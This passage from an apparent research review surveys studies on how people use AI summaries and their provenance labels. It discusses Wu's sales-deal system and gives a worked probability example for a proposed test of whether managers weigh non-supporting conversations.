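Larger experiments have measured the influence of summaries but did not vary their sources. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search pages, and those who saw an AI summary shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support toward its position. The table sorts the main kinds of study by the last stage each measured.

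| Last stage measured | Kind of study | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Satisfaction or usability survey | *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, click-to-inspect |
| Noticed | Check that people saw the label | The label check in *Label Over Logic?* |
| Opened | Log of clicks or hovering | Ding and colleagues' chatbot experiment |
| Understood | Interpretation of source ratings alone | Kelly and colleagues' test with intelligence analysts |
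| Remembered | Delayed test of source memory | Zindulka and colleagues' test after a week |
| Judgment or performance, source quality not varied | Comparison with and without AI, or before and after it | Goh and colleagues, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Scout, Nielsen and colleagues |
| Stated decision, source quality varied, no AI summary | Abstracts with different methods and funding | Kesselheim and colleagues |

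The pediatric discharge trial doesn't fit any row because it measured which errors clinicians corrected in AI drafts, not how they used provenance. A short literature search found no study that meets the full test, which requires professionals, AI summaries, sources of different quality, and a group that reads the full record.

Companies are already deploying provenance labels without this evidence. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes a system that reads recorded sales conversations and fills in why a deal succeeded or failed. The system never overwrites a person's entry, flags everything it writes as machine-generated, and links each claim to the conversations that support it. But Wu, who works at the software company Atlassian, reports not having studied how the entries affect people's decisions, and concludes that "we cannot claim the provenance is used".

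Wu's own analysis suggests testing whether managers consider the total number of conversations, not just the number that support a reason. Suppose a reason applies to 20% of deals. The AI detects it in 90% of conversations when it applies and wrongly reports it in 20% when it doesn't. If two of three conversations support the reason, the chance that it applies is about 39%, assuming the conversations are independent. If two of six support it, the chance is about 0.1%. A manager who follows the links would find two supporting conversations in both cases.

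Researchers could show one group of managers only those links and show a second group the same links plus the line "four other conversations did not support this". They could then measure whether the second group is less likely to act on the claim. Wu warns that the entries concern the work of identifiable employees, so a first test should use old deals with the names removed.
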